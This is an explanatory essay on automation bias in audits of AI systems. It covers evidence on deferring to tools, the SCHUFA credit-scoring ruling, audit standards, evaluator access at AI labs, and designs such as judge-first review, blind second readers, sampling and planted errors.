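Following a tool is sometimes simply the best decision. Suppose a tool answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an auditor 85%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the tool is

(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 77%

An auditor with no further information should therefore accept the tool's answer. An auditor who overruled it whenever they disagreed would be right 85% of the time instead of 95%. On this view, much of what experimenters call automation bias may be a sensible habit that looks foolish only because their experiments contain so many planted errors.

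Evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose accuracy by deferring too little to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done better on average by submitting its answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a human or the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI help.

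The argument is sound when the auditor knows how accurate the tool is and can only choose between two answers, but neither condition holds in most audits.

A tool with a high average accuracy can have a blind spot, as the dashboard's storage test does. Suppose a tool is right on 99% of questions about storage periods and access rights but wrong on every question about missing log fields. If missing fields make up 4% of the questions, its overall accuracy is still 95%. An auditor can sensibly defer to it about storage, but will make a mistake by relying on it to check whether the log is missing the model version.

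Such a weakness can persist for a long time, even in widely used medical tools. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. An outside study then found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they could not judge its accuracy across thousands. Even a well-tested tool may need adjusting for a new setting. Google's mammography AI found more cancers than first readers in 115,973 past examinations, yet *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that its threshold had to be recalibrated when 12 sites tried it on current cases.

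Cancer registers record missed cancers, but there is no equivalent record of missed faults in hiring systems. An audit firm would therefore have to build its own test set, with answers from people who had not seen the tool's results, before it could claim that deferring to the tool was rational.

### What a less accurate auditor can add

An auditor who is less accurate than the tool can still improve the result if the two make different errors. Suppose the tool finds 90 of 100 faults and the auditor alone would find 60. Together they find about 96 if their errors are independent, but only 90 if the auditor finds nothing that the tool misses. An auditor who always defers to the tool also adds nothing, even if each decision to defer is rational.

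Language models and human auditors may make different errors. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine language models estimate account balances for a fictional manufacturer. The client's finance chief then objected that the estimate was too high, but gave no new evidence. No model lowered its estimate significantly, whereas earlier experiments had found that human auditors often give way to clients. A language model could therefore provide a valuable second opinion when a client is pressing for a favourable answer. But the auditors in Commerford's study discounted the AI most when the client's evidence looked solid, so algorithm aversion could lead auditors to ignore that opinion. AI can also widen what people look for, as when students in Park's study reported more successful attacks with AI agents.

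Auditors add to what the tool finds by looking beyond its flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food-assistance payments in the United States. Lowering the AI's detection rate for detectable errors from 100% to 60% reduced the number of jurisdictions that met the target from 21 to 17 when staff reviewed only the AI's flags, and from 27 to 25 when they also carried out ordinary reviews. The simulation used assumed success rates, but its results illustrate why a separate search makes the outcome less dependent on the tool.

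Auditors can also check the evidence themselves, which the argument for deference leaves out. If the tool rates the logs as adequate and the auditor doubts it, opening the logs may settle the matter in minutes. The 77% chance that the tool is right then matters much less than how long the check takes. Deference is easier to defend when a check would take days and a mistake would do little harm, or when the raw records are unavailable.

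Auditors who often defer to a tool may also lose some of the skill that makes their second opinion useful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, an audit firm cannot measure its auditors' unaided ability once and rely on that figure for years.

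## Law, audit standards and access to raw evidence

An auditor who defers to a tool still signs the conformity judgment and is responsible for it. Similarly, in consumer credit, one company often calculates a score and another formally decides whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled that calculating the score can itself count as the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

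SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the result to banks and other businesses. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a woman who failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

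Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating a score is such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU examined three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
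2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, so its work met this condition.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The CJEU concluded that a credit score is itself a decision if the bank draws strongly on it, giving it a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. This applies even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

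They also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, since it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. However, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about how banks use scores rather than investigating this itself. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the CJEU also left that court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception.

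The ruling applies to audits only by analogy, because Article 22 protects individuals and a conformity judgment concerns a system or an organisation. (It could apply directly to the hiring system in the logging example, if recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low rank.) But the gap that worried the judges also exists in audits. A tool vendor that keeps its weights secret and says the auditor decides is in much the same position as SCHUFA, and Delve defended itself in a similar way. An auditor who cannot explain why the logging requirement scored 95 is like the bank.

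The analogy is weaker on the question of influence. Banks might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because they follow the score, or because they look at the same debts and reach the same conclusion. If a tool and an auditor each judge 95% of requirements correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 90.5% without either influencing the other. Frequent agreement is therefore weak evidence that a tool has made the auditor's judgment. A better test is to change the tool's output while keeping the evidence the same.

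### How German courts looked for proof

After the ruling, people who sued SCHUFA had to show that its score had played a determining role. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, written before Germany's top civil court ruled on the matter, describes how lower courts disagreed about what this required.

| Court | What it accepted or required |
|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court (2024) | An abstract risk that the score would be decisive was enough |
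| Bamberg Regional Court (2025) | Businesses' paid use of the score, together with letters from banks, was enough |
| Bayreuth Regional Court (2025) | The court presumed that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA failed to rebut this |
| Munich and Nuremberg Higher Regional Courts (2025) | The claimant had to prove that the score determined the particular decision |

The Bayreuth court reasoned that in highly automated, high-volume business, a negative SCHUFA result would almost always lead to a refusal, though other factors might matter for a large loan. The higher regional courts pointed out that lenders also have to consider income, assets and collateral. Both arguments would apply to audits. An auditor who clears two hundred requirements in a week is more likely to be following the tool than one who spends the week on a single disputed finding.

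According to Hubrig (2026), in the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026 made it much easier for customers to prove that a SCHUFA score led to a refusal. If a refusal follows closely after SCHUFA sends a score, a court will now presume that the score caused it, so the customer no longer needs the bank's internal papers. But customers can demand details of the calculation and its weights only after the score has harmed them. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to scrutinise the scoring into a means of limiting damage afterwards. The four cases continue, because the judges set aside the earlier judgments and, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported, sent the cases back to Dresden.

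An audit firm could adapt the presumption about timing. If an auditor signs a drafted finding unchanged two minutes after opening it, the firm could presume that the tool made the judgment unless the auditor can show which records they examined. Some findings do take only two minutes to check, so the presumption would sometimes be wrong, but the auditor could then easily rebut it.

People with a right to an explanation can now expect a better one than SCHUFA originally gave. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) describes a case about a company that refused to extend an Austrian customer's mobile phone contract, in which the CJEU gave further instructions in February 2025 on what companies must tell people about the logic of an automated decision. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court then rejected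 the data protection commissioner's earlier view that SCHUFA had disclosed enough. The GDPR gives auditors no comparable right to learn how a compliance tool scored a company's logs, so they would have to get one from the vendor by contract.

Germany's new provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. When it was still a proposal, PayTechLaw described it as an attempt to create the legal exception that the GDPR allows, and was unsure whether it would satisfy EU law.

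### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4(b) requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". It particularly emphasises systems that produce information or recommendations for human decisions, such as those that rank job applicants.

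This duty falls on the provider. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article makes the individual recruiter liable for following a bad ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the focus on providers, because automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. Even if a provider adds a warning to the screen, it cannot give a recruiter more time for each application.

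Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should aim only for awareness of bias instead of regulating the risk directly. The experiments support their doubt, because Lyell's medical students and the doctors in Pakistan still made mistakes after warnings or training.

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act will rarely cover an auditor's own compliance tool. They apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement but not checking a company's compliance. A tool that follows only fixed rules written by people may not even count as an AI system under the Act. An auditor may therefore have to judge whether a hiring system helps recruiters resist automation bias while using a tool that doesn't have to be designed to help the auditor resist it.

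Even the makers of high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, including hiring systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Financial auditors and overreliance on tools

Financial audit has more detailed guidance on auditors' own tools. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors in many countries follow. Its *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2021) defines automation bias and gives an example. An auditor checking the value of a company's timber sees that the company's system reports much higher costs than last year. The auditor remembers hearing that timber prices have fallen, but does not investigate, trusting the system because the company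 built it specifically to track costs.

The IAASB suggests several remedies, some better supported by the experiments than others. It recommends training and internal campaigns on professional scepticism. Bonner and Majors reported that general warnings of this kind did not reduce the harm from pre-filled forms, so a campaign alone would probably achieve little.

The IAASB's advice on tool design is more promising. Some tools calculate materiality, the size of error that would matter to readers of the accounts, by applying a preset percentage. Such a tool may prompt auditors for an explanation only when they change the percentage. The IAASB suggests also prompting them to explain why the preset percentage is appropriate, so that keeping it no longer saves work. A compliance tool could likewise prompt auditors to justify accepting a draft verdict of "adequate". This would address automation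 bias that comes from avoiding effort, although auditors could still paste the same sentence into every file.

In another example, a tool searches a garden centre's accounts for 50 suspicious patterns, including entries made at weekends. The centre opens at weekends, so those entries are normal. But it closes in December and January, and the tool has no test for revenue recorded in those months. The auditor discusses the patterns with a more experienced colleague, drops the irrelevant ones and writes a new test. In the logging example, an auditor would similarly ask what someone needs to know to explain a ranking, then add a test for the model version.

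The guidance is not binding, but it refers to standards that bind financial auditors. When these auditors use information from a client's systems, they must, as necessary, obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. They must also evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. An AI auditor who applied the same rule would have good reason to open the hiring system's logs, because 180 days of accurate entries would not be detailed enough to explain a ranking if they omitted the model version.

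Auditors can find it hard to evaluate the tool itself. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that firms have begun using AI tools that reach conclusions in ways that are difficult to understand. Outside suppliers also typically limit what they reveal about how they built a tool, to protect their intellectual property. This affects small firms most because they buy or license more of their tools, and some are reluctant to do so because they fear regulatory scrutiny. A small AI audit firm that relies on a vendor's dashboard would have the same difficulty evaluating it.

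The board then held eight roundtables in late 2025 with 243 participants, including auditors, regulators and investors. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants regard human oversight as non-negotiable and expect AI agents eventually to coordinate audits from start to finish. In December 2025 the board chose to write more non-binding guidance on these tools, partly because it can update guidance faster than standards. It planned to discuss an action plan in March 2026. Speed is a sensible reason when tools change every few months, but firms can ignore guidance they find inconvenient. Insisting on human oversight also doesn't specify how much of the evidence a person has to examine.

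The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The guidance includes an example of a tool that identifies unusual accounting entries, and covers what firms should document about such tools. The FRC also reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools, and found that the firms did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. A firm that only tracks how many auditors use a tool may not know how many problems they miss because of it.

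In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has dealt with the subject mainly through its general rules on evidence and supervision. In 2024 it amended its standards to cover analysis that auditors carry out with technology. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, and they require an auditor who uses evidence from one procedure for several purposes to design the procedure to achieve each of them. AI auditors don't have to follow this rule, but it would be a good remedy for careless control mapping. An auditor who wanted to use one log file to support a product requirement, a security control and a management process would have to ask what each of them needs.

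PCAOB staff also asked audit firms about generative AI in 2024. The firms said they used it mostly for administration and research, and that the people who used it remained responsible for the result. Those answers are more than two years old, and tools now draft findings, which is work much closer to the auditor's judgment.

### The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Certification bodies must ensure that their audit teams understand AI technology and its risks, as well as how to audit a management system.

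This knowledge would help an auditor recognise that a log without model versions is inadequate, but only if the auditor looks at the log. It may not protect them from automation bias, since even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study.

The rules on evidence in ISO/IEC 17021-1 may help more. Auditors must collect information by appropriate sampling and verify it before it counts as audit evidence. They must also interview people and observe the company's work, as well as review documents and records. Interviews can reveal facts that the company's log settings do not show. The standard makes it harder to base a whole audit on what the software collected, although the IAASB's guidance deals more directly with reliance on software.

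The certification body must also have someone who did not take part in the audit make the final decision. This helps guard against pressure from the client, but is less effective against the tool's influence if that person reads only the audit file, which may contain the same scores and summaries that influenced the auditor. Skitka's experiment with pairs also suggests that a second person adds little protection against automation bias.

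### Unchecked AI output and fines

There is little evidence that checking AI output reduces regulatory trouble. In one recent study, Enhesa, which sells information on regulation, surveyed 273 senior decision-makers at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) reports that 40% of the compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Of the teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of the others. In November, Hodge's *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (2026) highlighted the same comparison.

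The figures show that skipping checks correlates with fines, not that it causes them. Teams that skip checks may also be short of staff or careless in other ways, and would then get more fines even without AI. Some fines may predate the company's use of AI. The EHS Today headline refers to "higher fines", but the figures show how many teams reported a fine, not how large it was.

The 37% figure is also less certain if the group that skips all checks is small. If the group had 30 teams, for example, 37% would be only 11 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 54%. Of all respondents, 56% said they had had a negative outcome from unverified or incorrect AI output. This is more direct evidence of harm, but it relies on respondents' own view of the cause. The survey covers companies' compliance staff, so it also provides little evidence about outside auditors.

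### Who selects the evidence at AI laboratories

An auditor can follow every rule about checking evidence and still miss a problem if the company chooses what the auditor sees. The AI Act addresses this where it requires a notified body. Under Annex VII, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary for its work. It can demand further evidence, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.

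Hiring systems do not need assessment by a notified body, so an outside auditor whom the maker engages voluntarily has only the access the maker agrees to give.

The largest AI laboratories also use agreements to decide what outsiders can see. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

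In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

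This shows why access to the underlying records matters, although it is not evidence of automation bias, because the disagreement was with a company's report, not a tool's output. An evaluator who had only the risk report could have checked whether its argument was consistent, but would have had much less basis for saying it understated the pace. An AI auditor who reads a compliance tool's summary without opening the logs is similarly limited.

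Readers of METR's assessment see less evidence than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. They at least know that evidence is missing, which users of a compliance dashboard often don't when every check shows green.

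OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for what it calls embedded assessments, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope, which may limit them more than the redactions do, because assessors have already seen the redacted information and can take it into account, but a narrow scope can keep them from finding it.

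Even an evaluator with broad access cannot read everything. Six people inside a large company would probably have to rely on its search tools, dashboards and AI assistants to find the important records. This could expose them to automation bias too, although they would be much better able than most auditors to check a summary against its source.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines are for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

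The deadline for hiring auditors comes before the deadline for the standards, so companies may choose their auditors and agree on the terms of access before the standards exist. An auditor who starts early might have to renegotiate if the standards require evidence that the contract doesn't cover. If the standards don't cover access to raw records, the auditor's right to see them will depend on what the company agreed to in the contract.

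## Ways to keep the auditor's judgment independent

Even an auditor with a contractual right to the raw records might open them only after seeing the tool's verdict. An audit firm can have auditors read the records first, add a second reader, check a sample of the items the tool passed, plant errors, or make auditors explain how they reached their verdicts. These measures address different errors and vary widely in cost.

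### Recording a verdict before seeing the tool's

In a judge-first design, the auditor reads the requirement and the evidence, records a verdict, and only then sees the tool's score or draft. The auditor may then revise the verdict. This design mainly targets anchoring and commission errors. It can also reduce omission errors, but only if the evidence includes records that the tool did not select.

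Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first:

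- **Judge first.** They answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** The suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On request.** The suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.

The table shows what happened on the questions the AI got wrong.

| How participants worked | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | |
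| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three think-first designs | 27% | 48% |

The think-first designs prevented a little under half of the harm from the AI's mistakes. They made no measurable difference to accuracy across all questions (57%, against 56% with immediate suggestions), probably because participants also followed less of the AI's good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

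Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure how much participants enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs helped both those who enjoyed effort more and those who enjoyed it less to pick the right ingredient. But only those who enjoyed it more clearly improved on the complete answer, which included the best replacement. Their score rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. In an audit firm, think-first designs might likewise help least the staff who are most inclined to take shortcuts.

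Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex. They rated them only slightly lower on trust and preference, and those differences could be chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A firm that chooses a compliance tool by asking auditors which one they enjoy using could easily pick the one whose mistakes they are least likely to catch.

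In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of judging first in isolation, and with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Some saw an AI's estimates alongside the image, and others saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who judged first rarely changed their diagnosis, and they agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its estimates from the start gained only slightly in accuracy because they also followed its mistakes.

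Judging first took the radiologists no extra time. Auditors should not expect the same, because a radiologist has to look at the image either way, while an auditor who starts from a green status may never open the logs. The experiment's form set all 33 answers to "no" at the start, so a radiologist who skipped a finding recorded it as absent. A form that auditors fill in before seeing the tool's output needs blank fields and a separate entry for "not checked".

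Other research supports both the benefit and the drawback of judging before seeing the AI's answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people who judge first rely less on wrong recommendations, but that experts who do so also make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are. One study it cites found no difference in accuracy between the two orders. People may also find it hard to give up their first answer. In an analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, but only 35.9% when they had been most confident. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but otherwise an auditor who judges first is anchored to their own answer instead of the tool's.

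Order matters for summaries too. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products on a five-point scale as they read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order. The paper's estimates imply that the summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful than the summary, and often underestimated its influence on them. Shopping is very different from auditing, but showing the raw records before the summary would take a tool vendor very little effort.

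### Why explanations often fail

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Explanations of the AI appeal to vendors because they add information without making anyone wait, but experiments suggest they are a poor substitute for looking at the evidence.

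The meal experiment shows why. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so the list left it out. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have found the mistake, but participants who immediately saw the explanation picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

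Expertise offers limited protection against automation bias. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people made more errors with its suggestion than with no AI, whether the suggestion came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. With the label alone, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and lay participants in 75.5%.

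Explanations can help when they make checking much less work than doing the whole task, as research cited by Liu and Gao suggests. A useful explanation is therefore specific enough for an auditor to disprove quickly if it is wrong. For example, an auditor can refute a false claim that "field 14 of every log entry holds the model version" in seconds by opening an entry, but would have to repeat the assessment to find out whether "the logging arrangements are comprehensive".

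When the tool overlooks something, the auditor may have no statement to refute. To make gaps easier to spot, the tool could list the fields needed to reconstruct a ranking next to the fields it found in the logs. The meal experiment shows that such a list helps only if somebody compares it with the evidence. The firm could therefore require the auditor to tick off each field against a real entry. Liu and Gao's language models also did better when they checked a tool's claims separately before judging.

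The tool can also leave more of the conclusion to the auditor. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which people did better with several data points than with one aggregate score. "Evaluative AI" goes further, offering evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending any. The auditor then has no recommendation to copy, but the tool still selects the evidence.

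### Blind second readers and reviewers

A second reader can assess the evidence without seeing the first verdict, or can review that verdict and its reasons. The blind assessment takes about as much work as the first one. A review takes less work and can catch faulty reasoning, such as a jump from "stored for 180 days" to "adequate", but the reviewer is more likely to miss what the first reader missed.

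Breast screening gives a rough idea of the difference. Taib's experienced readers caught 71% of the AI's misses when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. If auditors did the same, a blind reader would find about seven of the ten false claims among the 960 that the tool passed in the earlier example, and a reader who saw the tool's verdicts would find about four. No comparable test on auditors seems to exist.

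The second auditor must not see the tool's output or the first auditor's conclusions before making a judgment. Two auditors who work separately but see the same dashboard showing a pass do not give independent opinions. The second auditor should also choose which log entries to open, instead of relying on a selection made by the tool.

Blind reading produces disagreements. Two readers who are each right 95% of the time will disagree on about 19 of 200 requirements if their errors are independent. A third person should settle these disagreements from the records. If a busy manager simply sides with whichever reader agrees with the tool, the tool's output determines the result.

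A firm should also decide in advance which requirements get a second opinion. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output were less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They may have felt surer of a diagnosis they had already recorded. Auditors who ask for a second opinion only when they feel doubtful would probably miss some of the cases that need one.

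### Sampling the claims that passed

An auditor can find omission errors with less work by reading a random sample of the claims the tool passed. The auditor sees each claim and the raw records but not the tool's verdict. Mixing in some claims the tool flagged also helps, because an auditor who knows that everything in the sample has passed will expect to find no errors.

In the earlier example, 10 of the 960 passed claims are false. A random sample of 100 has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 about 98%. But the auditor still has to recognise a false claim after opening it:

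| Share of false claims the auditor recognises | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 | In a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 98% |
| Half | 41% | 82% |

At 20 minutes per claim, the larger sample would take 100 hours and still contain only about three of the ten false claims on average. Sampling is therefore better for detecting a weakness in the tool than for removing every error. When an auditor finds a false pass, the team should work out what caused it and read every other claim that relies on the same test or document.

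An auditor who knows how the claims depend on one another can often sample them with far fewer checks. Suppose the 960 claims come from 96 answers that a platform copied ten times each, and all ten false claims are copies of one wrong answer. Checking one claim from each answer takes 96 checks and is certain to find a false one, while a random sample of 100 could miss all ten. This does not work if an answer is true for some of the linked questions and false for others, as with the vulnerability scan that Kekatos and colleagues describe. In that case, the auditor could also check a random sample of the copies.

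The company and the tool vendor should have no part in choosing the sample, because they could steer it towards well-documented claims, even without meaning to.

### Planted errors and airport screening

A random sample may contain too few errors to show how well auditors catch what the tool misses. A firm can measure this by planting errors that it knows the tool will pass. For example, it might remove the model version from copies of some complete logs, confirm that the tool still passes them, and see whether the auditor notices. After the auditor records a verdict, the firm reveals the planted error and restores the original logs for the actual assessment.

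Airports have done something similar for years. Their threat image projection systems insert images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. Airports use the results to monitor staff, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

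Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images are needed before a score depends more on the screener than on luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores with consequences, such as compulsory training. Reaching that level took 214 images on average.

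Researchers also compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Screeners with better scores were more likely to pass the covert tests. But the screeners found only 79% of the items in those tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Scores on planted errors can therefore be used to rank people or track changes over time, but they probably overstate how many real problems those people catch.

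Some planted images are easy to spot because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 planted images, each with and without the threat. About one in six images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The distortion is small, but it could be larger in an audit. If someone deletes a field from the logs to plant a flaw but leaves its description in the manual, the auditor may notice the contradiction and never ask whether the logs are adequate.

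AI audits also involve far fewer judgments than airport security. At this airport, about 3% of bags contained a planted image. At that rate, an auditor would have to assess more than 3,000 requirements, or about 17 audits of 200 requirements each, to see 100 planted errors. Most firms could not grade individual auditors fairly, but they could pool the results. If a team catches 20 of 50 planted errors, its catch rate is 40% (95% confidence interval roughly 28% to 54%), which is precise enough to show that the team misses many errors.

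Planting errors may also improve attention. People tend to overlook rare things, and only about 1% of the passed claims in the example are false. Planting 20 errors would raise that to about 3%. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no planted threat. An auditor who has just found the planted error might relax in the same way, so a firm should not plant exactly one error in every file. The firm also needs the client's agreement and a reliable way to remove every planted error before anyone signs.

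### Accountability for what?

Signing an audit already makes the auditor accountable, but experiments suggest that the effect of accountability depends on what people expect to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students in a flight simulation. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Making students accountable for response speed or for keeping the target centred did not reduce these errors.

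Later student research had similar results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

Results outside the student experiments are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that telling professional pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. In the hiring study described by BrainFacts, stressing people's responsibility for the final decision did not help either. Professionals already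 know they are responsible, so a reminder may add little.

The distinction between accuracy and speed is probably the most useful result for an audit firm. An auditor signs for the accuracy of a conclusion, but may in practice answer mainly for speed if a manager asks about hours and deadlines every week.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found that it usually works best when people know about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. Wilkins points out that most workers do know their audience, such as a manager. The auditors in Koreff and Perreault's experiment knew what their partner wanted, and this affected how they used the evidence. A firm could tell auditors at the start that someone will question them about several verdicts, then choose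 the questioner and the verdicts at random once the work is finished. This would take a few hours per audit, but nobody seems to have tested it with auditors.

### A workflow for one audit

The designs can be combined so that the most expensive checks go to the requirements where a missed failure matters most:

1. **Sort the requirements.** Before opening the tool, the team marks a requirement as high-stakes if a missed failure could harm many people, if nobody would be likely to discover it later, or if other findings depend on it. Logging qualifies because other findings depend on it.
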